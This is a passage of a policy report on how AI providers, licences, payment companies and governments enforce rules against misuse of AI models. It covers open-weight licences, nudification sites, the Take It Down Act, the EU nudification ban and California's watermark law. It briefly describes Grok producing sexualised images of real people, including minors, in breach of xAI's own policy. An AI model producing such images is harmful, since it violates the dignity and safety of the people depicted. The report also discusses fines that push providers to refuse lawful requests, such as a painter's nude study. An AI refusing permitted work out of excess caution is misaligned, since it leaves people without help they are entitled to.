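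Meta would have a better claim under trademark law, because a company could infringe its trademark by selling an altered model as an official Llama product, whether or not anyone owns the weights.

### Developers' attempts at enforcement

Meta intended its first Llama model only for approved researchers, but the model leaked online. In March 2023, soon after the leak, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted copies. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. Under American law, a site normally restores contested material within about two weeks unless the complainant sues, so to continue, Meta would have had to prove in court that it owned the weights.

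The best-known breach of a Llama licence became public in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool. The researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy, which banned military use. It also called the role of one outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI.

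Nothing suggests that Meta sued or that the researchers deleted anything. Reuters found the work through published papers, so a less open project would probably have stayed unknown. The papers did not show that any army unit used ChatBIT. A few days later Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. A developer can waive a licence's rules for customers it favours.

Commercial terms have not worked much better. Lambert writes that almost nobody complies with display requirements like "Built with Muse", and Meta had a similar requirement for Llama. He says the new licence is unproven in court and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Its targets will most likely be large companies that owe it money, because they can be identified and have assets to lose.

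### Download sites and payment companies

A download site can gate a model it doesn't own, requiring users to give their details and accept the terms before downloading. Meta gates Llama 4 on Hugging Face and asks for a full legal name, a date of birth and an organisation, which gives it a record of who agreed. But the licence allows anyone who has the model to redistribute it, and Hugging Face also hosts ungated copies.

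A site can also remove a model. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an extremist message board. Removal works best before many people have copies. In August 2024 Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most popular image models, from its Hugging Face page. Other users soon put it back, which its licence allowed.

Civitai, a site where people share modified image models, shows what outside pressure can achieve. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt, identified almost 35,000 downloadable models built to imitate identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes.

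In May 2025 Civitai's card processor stopped serving it because of sexual content on the site. Within days Civitai banned every model that imitated a real person, a bigger change than any developer's licence had brought about in more than two years. Civitai cited new laws, but also told users that the ban was necessary to continue talks with other payment companies.

The effect outside Civitai was smaller. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media found over 5,000 of the same kind of model on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again after the ban. Still, people who had relied on Civitai's search page had a harder time finding them, and Civitai stopped earning money from them. Payment companies are a crude means of enforcement because they decide without a hearing, aren't accountable to voters, and may object to lawful erotica as readily as to abuse. They also have no influence over someone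 who runs a model at home without paying anyone.

### San Francisco's suit against "undressing" websites

Public authorities can act against the harm itself without relying on the licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The complaint described how developers had altered open-source image models to produce such pictures, as Henderson and Lemley note. Chiu did not sue the companies that made the original models.

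The suit relied on California's unfair competition law, which lets a city claim up to $2,500 for each unlawful business act. The unlawful acts included breaches of laws on deepfake pornography and sexual images of children. Chiu therefore did not need to show that anyone had agreed to terms or owned any weights.

By June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California. One operator, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction against running such sites. The payment equals the maximum penalty for 40 violations, so it was probably small compared with what a popular site could earn. The injunction matters more, because breaking it could lead to punishment for contempt. A site that only blocks Californians can keep operating elsewhere, at least until places such as the EU, which has since banned these apps, enforce their own rules.

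The police can also catch people who run a model privately, usually because they share the results. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg of Wisconsin with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. Instagram, not the model's developer, had reported him after he allegedly sent such images to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, because the US Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home, but kept the charges of making and sending them. Prosecutors appealed. If the ruling stands, some people who make such images with an open model and never share them may be beyond the reach of both a provider and the criminal law.

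### What users gain

Most people who run open models do so for ordinary reasons. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to another company. A journalist who fears the authorities does not have to give a provider a passport scan or a chat log. Users can also adapt a model to their needs. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was working with the Swedish government on a version trained for Swedish.

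An open model also can't be taken away once someone has downloaded it. The subscriber who lost 15 agents when OpenAI closed an account would still have them if they had run on a local model. When Anthropic withdrew its two strongest models in June 2026, every customer lost access to them.

Meta argues that open release also helps safety research. Outsiders can examine the model directly and repeat an experiment years later on the same version, whereas a provider may retire a hosted model. Open release does help researchers in this way, but it also lets attackers study the model.

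### How far open models undercut bans

How much an open model weakens a ban depends on what the banned user needs. Fraudsters need fluent, polite text, and small free models have been able to write it for years. If Larkfield's account is closed, it therefore loses some convenience and perhaps a few days setting up an open model. The same goes for propaganda, since some Chinese operators already run models on their own computers, according to one ChatGPT user.

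Yet many offenders still use closed models, probably in part because the best open models, most of them Chinese, remain some months behind them. Muse Spark Open does not change this. It has roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models, but Lambert ranks it behind Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Those months can matter when an attacker wants a model to break into networks largely on its own. If a closed model can find a certain kind of software flaw in January and an open model can do the same in September, bans and safeguards on the closed model give defenders eight months to find and repair those flaws first. Once the open model is out, a ban adds little protection against that use. The delay helps only if defenders use it, and it would be much harder to use against a new biological threat, since a vaccine can take longer than eight months to develop and distribute.

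Open-weight models can also catch up with closed ones sooner when providers fail to enforce their rules. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all publish weights, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused all three of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't tell how much any copying improved their models. If it helped, people who never had an Anthropic account can now use some of the abilities that Anthropic guards with bans.

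A developer has the most control over a model before publishing it. It can test the model, remove dangerous knowledge, delay the release or decide against it. Meta tested Muse Spark Open against its own framework for severe risks and concluded that the model met the thresholds for release. If that judgment is wrong, Meta can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall the first one.

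## What public law does and where it is missing

Prosecutors can charge someone who uses an open model to commit a crime, even though the developer can't recall the model. Public law also applies to the companies that make and sell models. The table sorts the main rules by what they do.

| What the law does | Examples | Who must obey | Who enforces it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes a harmful act, whatever tool the person used | Fraud, hacking and child abuse laws; the US Take It Down Act | Everyone; some platforms | Police and prosecutors; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency | Prison and fines; up to $53,088 per violation for platforms |
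| Regulates a provider's own terms | The EU AI Act's documentation rules; California's AI Transparency Act | Developers | The EU's AI Office; California's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel | EU: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. California: $5,000 per violation per day |
| Bans a product | The EU ban on "nudification" apps | Companies that sell such systems or use them professionally | National authorities and the AI Office | Up to 7% of turnover or €35 million |
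| Controls who gets a model | US export controls | Developers | US Commerce Department | Fines, and prison for wilful violations |

### Crimes that do not depend on the tool

Courts already use ordinary fraud laws, which would also apply to Larkfield, to punish people who commit fraud with AI. In November 2026 a federal court in Florida sentenced a man to 47 months in prison for impersonating a popular streamer and defrauding investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. He had used AI to mimic the streamer's voice, according to the US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026).

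Child abuse law works similarly. In September a Utah man was sentenced to five years in prison after police found digitally altered images on his phone, according to the department's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). American law treats an altered photograph of a real child more strictly than a picture of an invented one. That may be why possession was enough to convict him, although a judge dismissed the possession charge against Steven Anderegg.

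The Take It Down Act of 2025 fills a gap in the older statutes by making it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI images. Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler had received 15 years for crimes involving both real and AI-generated images. The Act's maximum sentence is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for an image of a child. Most of Strahler's sentence is therefore probably for his other crimes, which included threats of violence against many victims.

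Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes a covered platform as a website, app or online service that provides a forum for user-generated content. That description fits X, where Grok posted its pictures, but is a poorer fit for a chatbot that shows an image only to the person who asked for it.

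The Act does not punish someone who makes an image but does not share it. A man who uses Grok to undress a colleague in a photo for his own viewing breaks the provider's policy but does not violate the Act.

American authorities can sometimes reach offenders abroad. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reported that a Manhattan judge had let a Ukrainian developer return home after a year in custody for running a site that made fake identity documents with AI, the same site 404 Media had used to pass OKX's identity check. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized web addresses that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The operators of a seized site lose its address and audience but can register another address.

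Such cases are rare compared with the number of crimes. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, while federal courts sentence roughly 5,000 people a year for all fraud and theft, online or not. State courts sentence more, and one fraudster can cause hundreds of complaints, so an offender's chance of punishment is higher than the ratio of those figures. It is still low enough that a careful fraudster in another country can expect never to be prosecuted.

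### Rules about a provider's own terms

Some statutes deal directly with the provider's terms. The EU AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give information to businesses that build on the models. Both must include the model's acceptable use policy. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

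The documentation rules require a company to write its policy down, but they don't dictate what the policy must forbid or require the company to ban anyone. OpenAI's policy for gpt-oss, which requires only compliance with the law, would satisfy them as well as Anthropic's long list does. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to produce these documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk. Developers of models that powerful must also assess and reduce serious risks, which can include misuse by customers.

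California's AI Transparency Act goes further by requiring a specific contract term. It applies to developers whose generative AI system is publicly accessible in California and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. They must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems make, so that detection tools can recognise them. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a developer that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to keep the marking function. If the developer knows that the licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

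The California Legislature's 2025 amendment, the *California AI Transparency Act*, delayed the start of these duties from January to August 2026. From January 2027, it will also prohibit sites that host models from knowingly offering systems that don't add the marks.

The technology news site TechInformed reports that a violation costs $5,000 and that each day counts as a new one. A developer that left a licence in place for 30 days after the deadline would therefore owe $150,000. That would be little for a company of OpenAI's size, but it could exceed what a small licensee pays.

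Henderson and Lemley warned lawmakers not to expect much from the licence requirement, because a licence may be unenforceable if nobody owns the model. They called it a "best-effort approach" that gives companies little incentive to comply. The statute partly addresses this problem. It directly orders licensees to stop using the system after their licence is revoked, and government lawyers can seek an injunction whether or not the developer owns a copyright or could win a contract case. But the order applies only to licensees, and someone who copies a model from a file-sharing site may not be one. The Act also fits poorly with the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no marking requirement and grants irrevocable copyright permission.

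The Act protects people who might mistake an AI image for a photograph, but it does not address other misuse. Larkfield's letters need no mark because they are text. If a licensee used fake photographs of law offices to defraud pensioners but kept the marks on them, the Act would not require the developer to revoke the license.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU has banned one kind of AI product because of how people misuse it. The ban, an amendment to the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits a company from offering a system in either of two situations:

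- The company intends the system to produce such material.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Grok would probably have met the second description at New Year 2026, when users obtained sexualised images of real people with ordinary requests.

The ban gives providers a legal reason to enforce their own rules. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Union regulation, list usage restrictions and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, along with filters and training a model to refuse. These measures count as adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, so a rule in the terms of service that nobody enforces would not be enough.

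According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), the main enforcers are national market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are legal. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the AI Office takes over when one company has made both the model and the product, or when the product is part of a very large online platform. Grok falls within both exceptions because xAI makes the model and the chatbot and has built the chatbot into X. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines.

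The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million a year would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000. A company like xAI risks a far larger fine than the small operators whose whole business is nudification. For those operators, an order to leave the market matters more than the fine, but authorities will struggle to enforce one against a site run from outside the EU.

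Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The AI Act also exempts purely personal, non-professional activity from its duties on users. The Act therefore does not cover a schoolboy who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate, though it does cover the company that sold him the app. National criminal law may apply to him, and an EU directive requires member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027. If he never shares the image, many countries may have no law against what he did.

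The second test does not apply if users must significantly modify the system to get the material. It is unclear how this applies to open image models, which people can adapt in minutes to imitate someone, as Civitai's users did. If regulators call that a significant modification, the person who publishes the adapted system is liable and the original developer is not. If they don't, almost every open image model could need safeguards that its users can remove. The recitals say only that corrective measures must be reasonable given how a company releases its system, and mention open-source releases as an example. The Commission may settle this in guidelines, and is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

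The United States has no comparable federal ban. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, but it based them on the Take It Down Act's rules for platforms. The companies' apparent offence was giving victims no way to request removal, so a company could fix this with a complaints form and keep selling the tool.

### Government control over access

The US government can also stop a provider from supplying a model to some or all customers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models for everyone until 1 July. US customers, including a hospital in Ohio, therefore lost access for 19 days too.

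An executive order that month also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell what would lead the government to object to a model.

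Access controls can keep a dangerous ability away from people no provider has caught doing anything wrong. That could be worthwhile for a model that can break into networks by itself. Access controls don't prevent ordinary fraud such as Larkfield's letters, which don't need a strong model. Export controls also work poorly against open models, because American export rules generally exclude published technology.

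Congress is considering three major bills on the most advanced models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by Transformer, a publication about AI policy, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would affect customers' misuse only indirectly:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its evaluations could still show that customers can easily get past a model's safeguards.
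- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a regulator could hold back a model whose safeguards were too weak.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. Larkfield's letters would not be unintended in this sense, because the model would be doing what the customer wanted.

None of the measures that Transformer describes would punish a customer, set rules for account bans or require a provider to enforce its usage policy. As of 4 December, none of the bills had become law.

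### Which sanctions reach which misuse

The next table lists these laws alongside the private sanctions described earlier. "Company" marks a sanction that only a provider can realistically impose, and "state" marks one that only a public authority or criminal court can impose.

| Misuse | Ending the use | Fines or damages | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use that a policy forbids | Company | Company, in theory | Nobody |
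| Crime by a customer the provider can identify | Both | Both | State |
| Crime by an anonymous or foreign user | Company, until the user returns; the state can sometimes seize a website | Usually nobody | State, but rarely |
| Use by a government that breaks the provider's policy | Company, at the risk of retaliation | Nobody in practice | Nobody in practice |
| Crime with an open-weight model | State | State | State |
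| Lawful use that an open model's licence forbids | Nobody in practice | Nobody in practice | Nobody |

The law doesn't need to fill every cell marked "nobody". For example, losing the account is enough punishment for writing a campaign leaflet with ChatGPT, and no one should go to prison for it.

Fraud is already a crime in nearly every country, so the gap for anonymous and foreign users comes from the difficulty of enforcing the law against them. Identity checks, referrals and cooperation between police forces can narrow that gap, but another statute against fraud would do very little.

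The law itself has gaps when the customer is a government. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, people who suspect secret surveillance struggle to challenge it in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

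Unlike Anthropic's contract, a federal law banning the mass analysis of Americans' data with AI would bind the Pentagon whether it bought from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and a supplier would not risk being blacklisted for insisting on the limit. Someone would still have to check compliance inside classified programmes. Congress's intelligence committees and the Pentagon's inspector general can see much more of that work than a supplier can, but their oversight depends on political will.

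### Who should draw the line

Henderson and Lemley think statutes, not companies' terms, should separate acceptable uses of AI from unacceptable ones. They argue that voters have some control over legislation, while a company writes its terms alone and has no particular reason to put the public's interest before its own. They don't favour every regulation, though, and think a ban on open models would be against the public interest.

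They also expected companies to enforce rules that protect their business before rules that protect the public, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic did cut off OpenAI's access for breaking its ban on building competing products. But the clearest lawsuits so far, Microsoft's and xAI's, concern sexual images, and no provider appears to have sued over distillation.

Private rules can also hinder people who look for flaws in AI models. Meta's licence terms prohibit removing a model's safety measures, and Henderson and Lemley note that the Llama 3.2 version made no exception for good-faith research. They report that AI companies have threatened to bring claims under their terms of service against researchers who published unwelcome results. Legislators can write an exception into the law. The EU's ban, for example, allows testers to check whether a system produces child abuse material where national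 law gives them a defence.

The strongest reason to keep private rules is that they can cover harm that American legislatures cannot constitutionally prohibit. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that the First Amendment protects some hate speech and disinformation, which a provider can still refuse to produce. The same freedom lets OpenAI refuse to write campaign leaflets, which Congress could not ban. Such refusals are tolerable while a campaign manager can buy similar help from a competitor. If one or two companies supplied nearly all AI writing tools, their policies would limit political speech more than any statute could.

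Private enforcement can also be faster than public law, but only if the company chooses to act. The EU ban applied about 11 months after the Grok scandal, which is quick for EU legislation. The first sentence under the Take It Down Act came about 16 months after the president signed it. A provider can add a rule to its policy in a day and close an account in seconds. However, xAI's policy already prohibited sexualised images of minors when Grok made them. The threat of a large fine may make companies more willing to act quickly.

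Providers know more about misuse than regulators do, because they can see the traffic and understand their models. If a legislature listed the signs of a distillation campaign, the list would be out of date within months. The EU ban deals with this by prescribing a result, leaving the methods to companies, and comparing their safeguards with the state of the art. But if every company's safeguards are weak, the state of the art is weak too. The separate requirement that safeguards demonstrably work helps limit this risk.

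Providers can also act across borders. Anthropic can close an account in Myanmar without asking a court there, while an American prosecutor needs another country to arrest the user. But closing the account affects only Anthropic's service, whereas a prison sentence would stop the user from using any provider or open model, at least for a while.

Providers' speed, knowledge and reach are good reasons to let them detect misuse and close accounts, but weaker reasons to let a provider decide alone which harms the public should be protected from. Legislators can decide that publicly, even if it takes them a year. When content causes no public harm, as with a novelist's explicit scene, the law can let providers choose whether to allow it, as long as customers have alternatives.

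Newman and Sawicki propose changing a different part of the contract by voiding one-sided terms that shift legal risks to users or limit their remedies, such as indemnities, compulsory arbitration and low caps on damages. A clear majority of the terms they studied limited damages, with total caps such as $100, $50 or even nothing. They do not object to rules against misuse, so a provider could still ban a fraudster. But a customer who lost a business through a mistaken ban would have a better chance of compensation.

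They doubt that clearer notices would help, because few people read terms, and disclosure can make an unenforceable term seem valid. They also want penalties for companies that keep using void terms. Since 1872, California has voided clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, yet employers there still put them in contracts and workers still obey them. A bill by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley would void arbitration clauses and class-action bans, but only for a new claim over the misuse of personal data.

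Voiding every indemnity would also remove a tool against deliberate misuse. xAI is using its clause to make Harwood cover its costs if the people in his images sue. Newman and Sawicki are mainly concerned about ordinary users who unknowingly infringe copyright. Lawmakers could protect those users by voiding indemnities for innocent mistakes but not for deliberate crimes.

### Companies as police

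Laws that rely on providers to prevent misuse can give them some of the work of the police without the limits that police face. A provider doesn't need a warrant to read a customer's chats or a hearing to ban them. This matters more as the state demands more of providers, because customers can't escape the duties that the law places on providers by switching to another one.

The fines in the EU's ban encourage caution. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million for inadequate safeguards, while a wrong refusal might cost it a €20 subscription. A careful company would therefore refuse some lawful requests, such as a painter's nude study or a surgeon's illustration. The recitals reduce this risk by stating that the ban does not cover unrealistic art, pictures of people who cannot be identified, or medical images made with consent. A painter who is refused also only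 misses out on a picture, and the company does not have to tell anyone about the request.

Reporting a customer can do far more harm than refusing a request, as the referrals to police showed. Another problem in the United States is that a search required by law may count as a search by the government. Laws that make providers prevent a result, or respond to a victim's complaint, are therefore safer than laws that make them look for suspects.

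Complaint systems can also be abused. The Take It Down Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting. Someone could make a false request to remove an embarrassing but lawful photograph, and a platform with 48 hours to decide has a strong incentive to comply.

California's licence rule comes closest to making a company impose punishments for the state. The developer has to decide, without a hearing, whether a licensee disabled the marks, and end its licence if it did. A developer that wrongly keeps a licence risks a penalty of $5,000 a day, but the Act sets no penalty for wrongly revoking one. In August 2026 the state Assembly was considering SB 1000, a bill to cut the deadline for revocation from 96 hours to 72. That would give a wrongly accused app company less time to save its product.

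Legislators could let the accused company keep its licence if it restores the marks within those days. They could also make a developer that revokes a licence without good evidence pay for the licensee's losses. They would then have to void terms that cap damages, because otherwise the developer could limit its payment to almost nothing.
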